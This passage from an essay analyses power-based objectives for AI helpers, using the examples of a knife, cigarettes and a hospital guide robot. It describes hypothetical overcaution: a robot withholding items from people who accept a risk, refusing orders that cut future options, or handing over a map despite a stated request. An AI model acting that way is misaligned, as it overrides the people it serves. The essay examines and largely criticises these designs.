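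Heitzig and Potham's robot would also sometimes withhold things that people could use to harm themselves. It compares the power someone would gain from a sharp knife, for example, with the power they would lose through an injury, and provides the knife if an injury is unlikely enough. Defenders can reply that any careful helper makes such judgements, and that this one doesn't judge whether the person's aims are good. That reply works for accidents but is weaker for someone who understands the risk and accepts it, such as a mountaineer who wants a rope, because the robot still counts the possible injury against providing it.

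*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, uses a different standard. It treats people as disempowered when they act on distorted beliefs or on values that aren't authentically their own, however many options they have. Under this standard, a couple who have a child and a mountaineer who climbs are not disempowered if that is what they truly value. But somebody has to decide which values are authentic, which invites another kind of paternalism. Because transcripts rarely reveal a person's authentic values, the study measures only the *potential* for disempowerment, which mostly avoids this problem. A doctor, for example, has the potential to disempower a patient because the doctor controls both the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows.

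### People who prefer fewer options

Some people find a long list of options tiring or make more mistakes with it. Heitzig and Potham's measure already accounts for this, since it gives a higher score to a limited number of options for anyone who sometimes picks the wrong one. It accounts less well for the pessimists in Munuera and colleagues' experiments, who avoided choosing because they feared a mistake but rarely made one. An assistant that predicted their behaviour accurately would have little reason to spare them the choice. A simple remedy is to offer to choose for them, which adds one option and lets them ignore the others.

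A harder case is someone who wants to remove an option for good. Suppose a man who is trying to give up smoking asks a household robot to throw away his cigarettes. Once they are gone, he can no longer decide to smoke one that evening, so obeying seems to reduce his power. Heitzig and Potham answer that "no cigarettes in the house" is also a goal, which he can't reach if the robot never obeys irreversible orders. Their robot would therefore ask him to confirm the order and then obey it. This argument is convincing for cigarettes, but by the same calculation the robot would refuse an order that took away enough of people's future power, as with the destroy button.

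### When the person's wish is known

Suppose a visitor asks a robot guide in a hospital for the maternity ward. The guide can walk her there, which leaves no time to visit any of the other three wards, or hand her a map, which gives her a 70% chance of finding whichever ward she wants. With an exponent of 2, her individual power is log₂(4 × 0.49), or 0.97 bits, with the map, and log₂ 1, or 0 bits, if the guide walks her there. A guide that maximizes her power and ignores her request would therefore hand her the map, which is the wrong choice because she has said where she wants to go.

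Heitzig and Potham's robot can avoid this mistake without modelling her wishes if it promises in advance to take visitors to whichever ward they name. Each visitor can then reach any of the four wards with certainty, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. The promise has to be binding because, once a visitor has named a ward, walking her there once again scores 0 bits and giving her the map scores 0.97, so a robot that could reconsider would give her the map.

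A promise to follow instructions doesn't help someone who gives none. If a woman arrives in labour and can't speak, the guide has to infer what she wants. It can weight each ward by the probability that she wants it, a middle course that Heitzig and Potham suggest. If it is 90% sure that she wants the maternity ward, walking her there scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while the map scores 0.49 whichever ward she wants. Walking her there is better whenever the guide is more than 49% sure. Weighting brings back the risk of a wrong guess, but here refusing to guess would be worse.
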